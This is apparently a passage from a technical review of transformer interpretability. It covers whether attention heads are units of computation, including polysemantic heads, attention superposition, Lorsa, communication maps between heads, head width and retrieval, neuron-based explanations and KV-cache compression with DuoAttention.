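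In this inspection, about 90% of GPT-2's heads appeared to have at least two roles, and the annotator could often name those roles. He and colleagues misread the result when they cite it as evidence that attempts to interpret the heads failed for more than 90% of them. For head 10.2, the features led to two specific predictions, and both held up.

The two findings call for different responses. A head with three readable jobs needs a longer description or a method for separating the jobs. A head with no readable job may have too many jobs to list, or it may perform part of a computation that several heads share, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out.

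### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

HeadVis is an interactive tool for examining what a head does across a large sample of text. For any two tokens, it can also show why one attends to the other. It does this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, the same method Kamath and colleagues used on the sentence about Aunt Sally.

Suppose that a dictionary of features describes the residual stream at both positions. Write $a_f$ for the strength of feature $f$ at the current position, $b_g$ for the strength of feature $g$ at the earlier one, and $v_f$ and $v_g$ for their directions. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score is

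$$s = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\, (W_Q v_f)\cdot(W_K v_g) + \text{error}$$

The error term is the part that the dictionary doesn't capture. Each of the other terms corresponds to one pair of features, so a researcher can rank the pairs by the size of their terms to see what the head matched.

Suppose the current token has a feature for "line ends in an 'ee' sound" with strength 2 and a feature for "noun" with strength 1. The earlier token has a feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound" with strength 3. If the head's weights give a product of 1 for the two "ee" features and 0.1 for the noun and newline features, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so almost all of the score comes from the matching sounds.

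The same approach works for the OV circuit, where each pair links a feature at the attended token with a feature the head writes.

These lists explain the score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other tokens. If a head attends to one kind of token when it is present and otherwise to another kind, a list for a single pair of tokens will not show this rule. In models with rotary position embeddings, the score also depends on the tokens' positions, which the features alone do not capture.

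### An induction head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Heads in the early layers mostly match identical tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for instance across languages, between antonyms, or between the first items of two lists.

One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the newline that followed "dream". This is not literal induction, because the two words are different. The pair of features that contributes most to the attention score matches the sound at the end of the current line with a newline that came after the same sound.

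The head then copies as a literal induction head would. It reads a feature for "this token is a newline" and writes one for "output a newline", which makes the model more likely to end the line after the rhyme.

The usual induction score counts only matches between identical tokens. A researcher who relied on it would mistake this head for a weak induction head, although it follows the same rule with a different kind of match.

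### A head with three unrelated behaviours

The next head came from earlier Anthropic research on how the model decides when to break a line. In that work it measured the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one, with help from heads in the layer before that count characters. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on ordinary text, they found two more behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Attention |
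|---|---|---|
| Line width | Text with fixed-width lines | From a newline to the previous newline |
| Split years | "1776" as "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Split words | "interpretability" as "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

The head might perform the same function in all three cases even though the tokens differ. To check, Luger and colleagues examined its queries, keys and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, and they covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

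They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. They have not run a stricter test, which would involve finding weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking that the three together reproduce the original head.

Even the simplest of the three behaviours was narrower than it looked. The feature pairs suggested that the head joins the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this limit, so a description can fit every example a researcher has seen and still be wrong about others.

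A head can have several jobs without making its output ambiguous to later layers. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write information about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later layers can read each separately. A single neuron in a feed-forward block always writes in the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

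### One general job or many related ones?

Kamath and colleagues found the third head while studying multiple-choice questions. One question asked when the Second World War ended, and option B was 1945. Some heads matched a "correct answer" feature at option B with an "about to answer a multiple-choice question" feature at the end of the prompt. The OV circuit then passed on the label "B". They supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it to the other options.

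On ordinary text, none of the examples that activated this answer-selection head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. This is unsurprising, because such questions are rare and a model is unlikely to have a head just for them. But the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing instead, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters.

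The feature pairs suggested a common pattern. In a sentiment-classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head again matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a sign that the model was about to produce that kind of content. It then copied the matched content. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head's general job is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

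This description is broad enough to fit either a head with one job or a head with many jobs that happen to share a form. The examples use entirely different features, and the multiple-choice query never occurs together with the sentiment key.

The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. The same held for the queries. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

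Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, though they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they lack a description of the job precise enough to check against new text. Without one, it is hard to say what would count as an exception, so the head does not yet have an interpretation specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Attention to the item that does not belong

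The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, and it tends to link names that don't belong together. In one test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in a named country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were unrelated to location, this would happen about 20% of the time.

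The head's weights produce this effect. The researchers compared directions using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends to the foreign city by giving the country's own cities low attention scores, which the researchers call same-set suppression.

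On ordinary text, the head's role is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places. Others contain only places from the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places, and they don't think they have fully explained even that part.

One example shows why such heads are hard to interpret from their attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, when the head processed "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head responded to those features, which a reader could not guess from the word "a".

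When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original example.

### Narrow tasks and ordinary text

The HeadVis study concludes that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The line-width head, for example, also does jobs unrelated to the one researchers found first. The answer-selection head's first job seems to be a special case of a broader one, as it was for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. The fourth head follows a rule almost perfectly on artificial sentences, but that rule explains only some of its behaviour on other text.

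Researchers usually find a head by giving the model a task, so most of the evidence about a head may show only one of its roles. Kamath and colleagues label the heads in their diagrams by their role on the prompt in question, and say they do not generally expect it to be the only one. Having several roles also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Disabling the line-width head would interfere with years and split words too, so a drop in general performance could come from any of the three.

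Luger and colleagues chose the study's four heads as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each situation is. They report finding the polysemantic head without much searching and expect to find more. They also examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could have missed rules that depend on several tokens competing for attention.

### Token types and context

Another approach is to ask how much of a head's behaviour follows from the words alone, before trying to name its job. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built a baseline for this. They measured how much attention a head gives, on average, from one entry in the vocabulary to another when both are in the text. Write $W_{st}$ for the average from token type $s$ to token type $t$. For a new text $X$, the predicted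 attention is

$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

Suppose a head's attention from "cold" is, on average, 0.3 to "was" and 0.1 to "October". If these are the only two types in the text, the predicted weights are 0.75 and 0.25, regardless of word order. Adler and colleagues combined these weights with the average value of each token type to predict the head's output. They call this prediction the head's mean field.

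They then ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their average output for each type of current token departs from the prediction. Heads near the top use something about the particular text that the token types do not supply:

| Position in the ranking | Kind of head | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Heads that move information about position | 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10, 2.7 |
| Top 20 | Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 |
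| Top 20 | Name movers and their backups | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.6, 10.10 |
| Top 20 | Heads that move other content, such as the topic | 5.2, 6.8, 8.3, 9.8 |
| Near the bottom | Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.2, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Near the bottom | Previous-token heads | 0.7, 1.0, 2.3, 2.5 |

Duplicate-token heads rank low because they attend from each token to others of the same type, so token type predicts their attention. Previous-token heads also rank low, even though their attention in any one text depends entirely on word order and the baseline predicts it badly. These errors cancel out over many texts because each word has typical predecessors. A low rank therefore means that a head's average behaviour follows from token types, but its attention in a particular text may still depend on context.

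The ranking puts previous-token heads near the bottom and the induction heads that use their output near the top. It splits another known circuit the same way, with duplicate-token heads near the bottom and name movers near the top. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the first head in each pair runs before the model has determined what it will need to look up, so it has to apply the same rule at every position. The second head then uses the first head's output for the text at hand.

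They also separated two sources of the departure. A head can attend to unexpected tokens, or the tokens it attends to can hold unusual information because of their context. For induction head 5.5, unexpected attention contributes 0.17 to the score and unusual information contributes 0.11. For name mover 9.6, the contributions are 0.10 and 0.16. An induction head therefore depends more on attending to the right tokens, while a name mover depends more on the information earlier layers have stored at those tokens.

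A head's rank does not show how many jobs it has, because a head with several simple jobs could rank low. Three of the top 20 heads still have no confident description. The labels for the heads that move content are also tentative, because they come from the few texts in which each head departed furthest from its prediction. For example, Adler and colleagues looked at eight texts for head 9.8 and found that its output pointed to the topic in all eight.

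The results do fit some of the earlier findings about GPT-2 small. When Adler and colleagues repeated a passage of 128 tokens, the departure from the baseline rose most in head 5.1, which Kissane and colleagues found needs long matches. That head is not among the top 20 on ordinary text, where long repetitions are less common.

The lists also suggest how later layers may have depended on three of the five heads whose removal did the most damage in Huang's copying test. Head 0.7 attends to the previous token, head 0.10 attends to duplicates, and head 1.3 moves information about position.

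## Is each job done by one head?

Some jobs have a main head, but several heads share many other jobs. Copying a repeated sequence depends heavily on the five strongest induction heads in some models, while other models copy almost as well without theirs. Retrieval can require two heads in different layers to work together. Researchers have therefore looked for other units of explanation, including groups of heads, subspaces of the residual stream, learned features and single neurons.

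Heads can share a job in several ways. They can be redundant, so that each can do the job alone, or they can work in sequence, each performing a different step. In attention superposition, several heads each supply part of one function while also serving others.

### Three functions in two heads

Suppose a layer with two heads has learned three completions: "keep … in mind", "salt … and pepper" and "piece … of cake". Each head can add only one number to the residual stream, $a$ for head 1 and $b$ for head 2. At "in", head 1 attends to "keep" and adds 1. At "and", head 2 attends to "salt" and adds 1. At "of", both heads attend to "piece" and each adds 1. A head with nothing to do attends to the first token of the text and adds 0. The final matrix turns the two numbers into logits:

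$$\text{mind} = a - b \qquad \text{pepper} = b - a \qquad \text{cake} = 0.6\,(a + b)$$

| Text so far | Head 1 | Head 2 | "mind" | "pepper" | "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1 | 0 | **1** | −1 | 0.6 |
| salt … and | 0 | 1 | −1 | **1** | 0.6 |
| piece … of | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1.2** |

The layer has more functions than heads, but the right word always gets the highest logit. This works because no two of the completions are ever correct at the same position. The drawback is some interference, since "cake" gets a logit of 0.6 even when it is irrelevant.

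The model completes "piece of" with "cake" only when both heads are active. Without head 1, it completes the phrase with "pepper", and without head 2, with "mind". Disabling head 1 also ruins "keep in mind". An experimenter who disabled only head 1 would correctly conclude that it matters for two unrelated phrases, but would not learn that "cake" also depends on head 2.

Real heads write in 64 or more dimensions, so a head can hold several functions that each use separate dimensions. Functions may still have to share dimensions, because there may be far more functions than dimensions available. He et al. cite an earlier constructed example with five functions in two heads. Such examples show that attention superposition is possible, but only tests on trained models can show whether it occurs in them.

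### Restricting each function to one head

Anthropic researchers ran such tests on an 18-layer language model in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, used multi-token transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce a layer's output using a large dictionary of features. Theirs had 100,000 features and worked in three steps:

1. At each earlier position, an encoder calculates how active each feature is.
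2. An attention step moves this activity to later positions.
3. At the later position, a decoder turns the activity into part of the layer's output.

In the second step, each feature $f$ has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's original heads:

$$A^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}$$

If a feature has a weight of 0.5 on each of two heads, and the heads give a token 0.8 and 0.4 of their attention, the feature's attention to that token is 0.6. The transcoder learns the weights $c_{f,h}$, which can be negative.

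Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

That is roughly the increase expected if a typical function used two to four heads, since the restricted version would need a separate feature for each. But a less flexible model usually fits worse anyway. Some features in the unrestricted version, for instance, attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. No single head can do this, because softmax weights are always positive, and the researchers do not know what these features are for. They consider the comparison moderate evidence for attention superposition and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

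Induction came closer to being done by one head. The induction features relied mainly on already known induction heads, and several features often used nearly the same combination of heads. These features attended to the same places but moved different information.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for representations shared between layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One dictionary for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. The researchers take this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. It is weaker evidence that the heads share a function, because heads compute their values from the residual stream. A property that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets of values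 even if the heads use it for different purposes.

### Replacing a layer with one-purpose units

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic's team had first tried a more ambitious approach, training a new attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems.

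He and colleagues made a similar idea work with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa unit reads one direction of the residual stream, $w_v$, and writes one direction, $w_o$. Its activity at position $i$ is a single number,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and it adds $z_i\, w_o$ to the output. Only the most active units at each token contribute:

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa |
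|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 | 2.25 million and 18 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 | 64 million and 512 million |

The units often have narrow jobs. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. For the second number, the units respond to a final 2, to the range 55 to 99 and to the range 38 to 63, which leaves only 62.

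To find out which original heads a unit corresponds to, He and colleagues divided each unit's output among the heads of the same layer in Pythia-160M. They counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90% of the unit. Their main text puts the share of units that draw on several heads at about 25%, but the detailed breakdown in their appendix implies about half:

| Heads needed for more than 90% of a unit | Share of units |
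|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

The estimate also depends on the cut-off. A unit that gets 92% of its output from one head counts as a one-head unit, while one that gets 88% counts as shared. Sharing is less surprising when the heads do the same kind of job. For example, a unit that performs induction only for the word "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads.

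Lorsa's units are about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. He et al. had GPT-4o describe a unit from some examples and predict its behaviour on others. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better than the autoencoders in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

These units are not fully independent, however. Every 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share one set of query and key weights. He and colleagues could not give each unit a small QK circuit of its own, because performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. The computation that decides where to attend may therefore be hard to break into one-dimensional parts. Most of the units were also inactive, and in one comparison the method left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Early attempts failed to find pairs of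 units that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do.

### Groups of linked heads

Another approach keeps the original heads and asks which of them belong together. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well each component's output matches what each later component reads. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix through which another reads from it, their coupling is

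$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each component uses a single direction, $C$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ignoring its sign. A component that writes along (1, 0) therefore has a coupling of 0.8 with one that reads along (0.8, 0.6). In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, randomly oriented components would have a coupling of about 0.04.

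This extends a score that Elhage and colleagues had applied to a few heads in small models. The map for GPT-2 small covers about 630 million possible links between heads, neurons and the matrices at either end of the model. Because the calculation uses only the weights, it took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and 11 minutes for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. For the same reason, a strong link shows that two components could communicate, but not that they do so on any given text.

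Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 small, judging each link against others of the same kind and layer distance. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the linked heads into five groups. One group of 30 heads contained the model's five strongest induction heads. Of all the heads, the previous-token head 4.11 coupled most strongly to the keys of each of these five, as the standard account of induction predicts.

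To test the group, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, and in GPT-2 small it is 12.4 nats. The table gives the share of this gain that disappeared when Wang mean-ablated different sets of heads in six models:

| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Whole group (number of heads) | Same number of heads from outside the group |
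|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the repeated block became harder to predict than the first one. The highest figure for five heads, 63.7%, comes from GPT-Neo, where removing random heads can also destroy most of the copying. Wang therefore treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, removing all five of the heads that look most like induction heads has little effect on copying, so other heads must be able to do their job.

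Damage to ordinary text was small for the five heads in GPT-2 small and larger for the group:

| Heads disabled in GPT-2 small | Copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

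A rise of 0.09 nats increases perplexity by about 9%, and a rise of 0.51 nats increases it by about 67%. The group is therefore important for copying but not specialised in it.

Wang attributes the results to redundancy, which fits part of this table. Disabling head 4.11 and the other 24 heads together does far more harm than the two separate effects added together, so they can partly replace each other. But the model loses most of its copying when these 25 heads are disabled, even though the five induction heads are still in place. If the 25 were only backups for copying, the induction heads should have been able to copy without them. Some of the 25 probably supply information that the induction heads need, so the group resembles a circuit with several stages more than a set of interchangeable heads.

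The results for some larger models are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 large, disabling the group raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120. A model this badly damaged would probably lose its ability to copy along with almost everything else. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of all the heads, so identifying it does little to narrow down the mechanism. Disabling it barely changed the loss on the first block of random tokens, but this is a poor check for general damage because even an intact model cannot predict random tokens.

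### Two directions in the residual stream

Wang also used the map to look for directions in the residual stream that copying depends on. The method ranks directions by their total coupling to all the heads and to the matrices at either end of the model. From the top ten, it selects the two that carry the most information about position compared with token identity, because induction depends on the order of tokens.

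To delete these directions, Wang removed the stream's component along them before every layer and before the final matrix. If they were the first two axes of a four-dimensional stream, for example, (4, −1, 3, 2) would become (0, 0, 3, 2). The deletion removed most of the copying gain in six models:

| Model | Copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
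| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain and raised the ordinary loss by at most 0.2 nats, so the chosen directions matter. But they matter for much more than copying, because deleting them raised the ordinary loss by at least 1.3 nats, which makes perplexity 3.7 times as high. In the Pythia models the rise was 8 to 10 nats, while a model that gave all of about 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a total loss of 10.8 nats. The Pythia models can then hardly predict text at all, and their failure to copy is therefore no evidence that the directions have a special connection with induction.

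The case is better in the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 small, deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most removed a similar share of the gain, 87.4%, but raised the ordinary loss by 7.0 nats. Wang's choice is more selective than that, but much less selective than disabling the group of 30 heads, which removed slightly more of the gain and raised the ordinary loss by only 0.51 nats.

### Two heads that retrieve together

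The gather and aggregate heads described earlier work in sequence. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* identifies one such pair in Llama 3.1 8B from their role in answering multiple-choice questions. The gather head, 16.22, collects each answer option at the line break that ends it, and the aggregate head, 17.24, then retrieves the letter of the correct option from that line break.

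Bick and colleagues tested the pair in a cut-down model. They removed everything after layer 17 and, in layers 16 and 17, all the other heads. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was as follows:

| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Other knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

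Guessing would score 25% on MMLU. With only one of the two heads, the model lost all its ability to choose the right letter, but its scores on the other tasks did not change. Those tasks compare the probabilities of complete answers, so the model does not have to find a letter in the prompt.

Bick and colleagues also restricted the gather head to attend only within each option, and the aggregate head to attend only to the line breaks. MMLU accuracy did not change. This result supports the description of what each head does, and ablation alone could not have provided that support.

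The cut-down model depends on a single pair of heads partly because Bick and colleagues had removed any others that might have compensated. They tested the full model on retrieving a number from a list of 20 word-number pairs. Accuracy was 85.6% with all heads intact, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. The full model therefore has other ways to retrieve, but both heads still contribute, so calling either one "the retrieval head" would leave out the other's contribution.

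### Fewer, wider heads

If heads were natural units for functions, changing their number and size should change how functions are divided among them. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (October 2026) tested this in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* by training models that differed only in how they divided the same attention budget into heads. The division varied only in the quarter of layers that can attend to the whole text. The other layers attend only to the last 512 tokens.

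Their results for models with 0.6 billion parameters are averages over three training runs. The long-text score, out of 100, covers 13 tasks in texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

| Dimensions per head | Heads in the layers tested | Retrieval heads | Share of heads | Long-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

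The number of retrieval heads stayed about the same although the models had very different numbers of heads. If a retrieval function needed a fixed number of dimensions, a head four times as wide could hold four such functions, and the count should have dropped to about two. This may be because a head has only one attention pattern, however wide it is, so a model that needs to attend to several places at once needs several heads. Percentages are also hard to compare between models, because changing the head size alone moved the share of retrieval heads from 7% to 26%.

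The models with wider heads also did better at retrieval, although individual runs varied a lot. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9, each from a single run. Two more designs suggest that the benefit comes mainly from wider queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Wide queries and keys with narrow values scored 37.8, whereas narrow queries and keys with wide values scored 31.3, no better than the model with the narrowest heads. This fits with the earlier finding that He and colleagues had difficulty shrinking the QK circuit of their units.

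Wider heads are only part of the explanation. Tokui and colleagues repeated the final stage of training, on long texts, with the attention matrices frozen. The model with the widest heads still improved by 7.4 points, while the one with the narrowest did not improve. Much of what the models learned about long texts must therefore have been in other parts, such as the feed-forward blocks.

### What each unit costs and explains

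| Unit | Cost of finding it | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | A few test texts and one ablation per head | Where information comes from and where it goes | The head's other jobs, and jobs it shares |
| Group of heads | Seconds to minutes from the weights, then ablation | Which heads a behaviour needs together | What each head contributes |
| Subspace | Much the same as for a group | Which directions a behaviour depends on | What else uses those directions |
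| Learned feature | Training a large dictionary | What a head matched and what it moved | Activity that the dictionary misses |
| Neuron | No training, but a model has many thousands | What the model computes at one position | How information moves between positions |

Learned features give the most detailed account of a single attention decision, but learning them takes a lot of computation. Lorsa, by He and colleagues, was trained on 800 million tokens for each model. The HeadVis examples, in which Luger and colleagues traced attention to rhymes and to places, rely on a dictionary of 10 million features. The computation required is one reason for the renewed interest in neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks.

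Researchers had largely stopped treating neurons as interpretable units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result does not rule out neurons that add different concepts in different texts.

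Shone and Dunlap also found that changing what a model recalls about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent related concepts. A function can therefore involve many units, whether neurons or heads, and still be interpretable if each unit's contribution makes sense.

In practice, neurons perform fairly well compared with trained tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons need no more units than those built from sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.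 For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Researchers disagree about how well this scales. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one Qwen model, keeping only the strongest 8% or so of neurons at each layer and token raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

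Neurons cannot replace heads in copying and retrieval, because only heads move information between positions. Neurons can still supply what the heads use. When Wang disabled the 100 neurons in GPT-2 small with the strongest coupling to the induction heads, the copying gain fell by less than 1%. Disabling the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats. Disabling random neurons removed 0.1% of the gain. Disabling just the five induction heads removed three times as much of the gain as disabling the top 1,000 neurons, and raised the loss on ordinary text slightly less.

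## What is gained by acting on retrieval heads?

Acting on retrieval heads can save a lot of memory with little loss of accuracy, and it helps some models use long texts better. Researchers have used these heads to decide which keys and values a model stores, to adjust its attention or predictions as it generates text, and to produce training data.

A method that acts on retrieval heads can work for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Most heads may not need the full cache, regardless of which heads keep it, and contrasting a model with almost any damaged copy of itself may improve its answers. The case for treating the head as a unit therefore depends on showing that the same method works less well on random heads or whole layers. Targeting retrieval heads usually works better than targeting random heads, though not on every task. Comparisons with whole layers are rare.

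### Storing the whole text in only some heads

The KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, because the model stores keys and values for every token in every layer. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, $G$ sets of keys and values per layer, $d$ numbers in each key or value, and $b$ bytes per number. A text of $T$ tokens then takes up

$$M = 2\,L\,G\,d\,b\,T$$

bytes. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 8 sets each, and its keys and values have 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 137 GB for a text of a million tokens (strictly, 1,048,576). Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, give the same total, which is more than a GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold.

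Their method keeps the full cache only for heads that need distant tokens. The others, which they call streaming heads, keep just the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. If a share $f$ of the heads keeps everything and the rest keep $w$ tokens each, the cache shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

$$f + (1 - f)\,\frac{w}{T}$$

Suppose a quarter of the heads in Llama 3 8B cache every token and the rest cache only 320, the number Xiao and colleagues used for long texts. At a million tokens, the heads limited to 320 add almost nothing, so the cache falls from 137 GB to about 34 GB. The model's 8 billion weights take up another 16 GB either way, so total memory falls from about 153 GB to 50 GB. The method mainly helps with long texts, since at 1,000 tokens the cache is still 49% of its original size.

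To choose the heads, Xiao and colleagues give each set of keys and values a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two outputs:

$$\alpha \times (\text{full attention}) + (1 - \alpha) \times (\text{first and recent tokens only})$$

DuoAttention identifies retrieval heads by training gates that mix each head's full attention with attention limited to the first and most recent tokens. Only the gates are trained, on long texts that contain ten random 32-word passkeys. The training keeps the model's final internal state close to that of the intact model while it recalls the passkeys, and a penalty pushes every gate towards 0, where attention is fully limited. Heads whose gates stay high count as retrieval heads because limiting their attention changes the model's output, whatever their attention patterns look like. In tests on a Mistral model, choosing heads this way preserved passkey recall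 much better than choosing them by their attention.

Llama 2 7B did about as well on the needle test with a full cache for a quarter of its heads as with a full cache for all of them. Llama 3 8B needed a full cache for half of its heads. A likely reason is that Llama 3 8B's heads share keys and values in groups of four, so the practical unit in such models is the group. The cache must store the whole text for a group if any one of its heads needs it. If 16% of heads needed distant text and were scattered at random, about half of the groups would contain at least one.

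Halving the cache barely affected short tasks. On a set of programming problems, Llama 3 70B scored 47.1% with half the cache and 47.9% with the full cache. When every head kept only the first and most recent tokens, with the same memory budget, it scored 5.6%. Treating heads differently clearly helps, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain depends on which heads keep the full cache.

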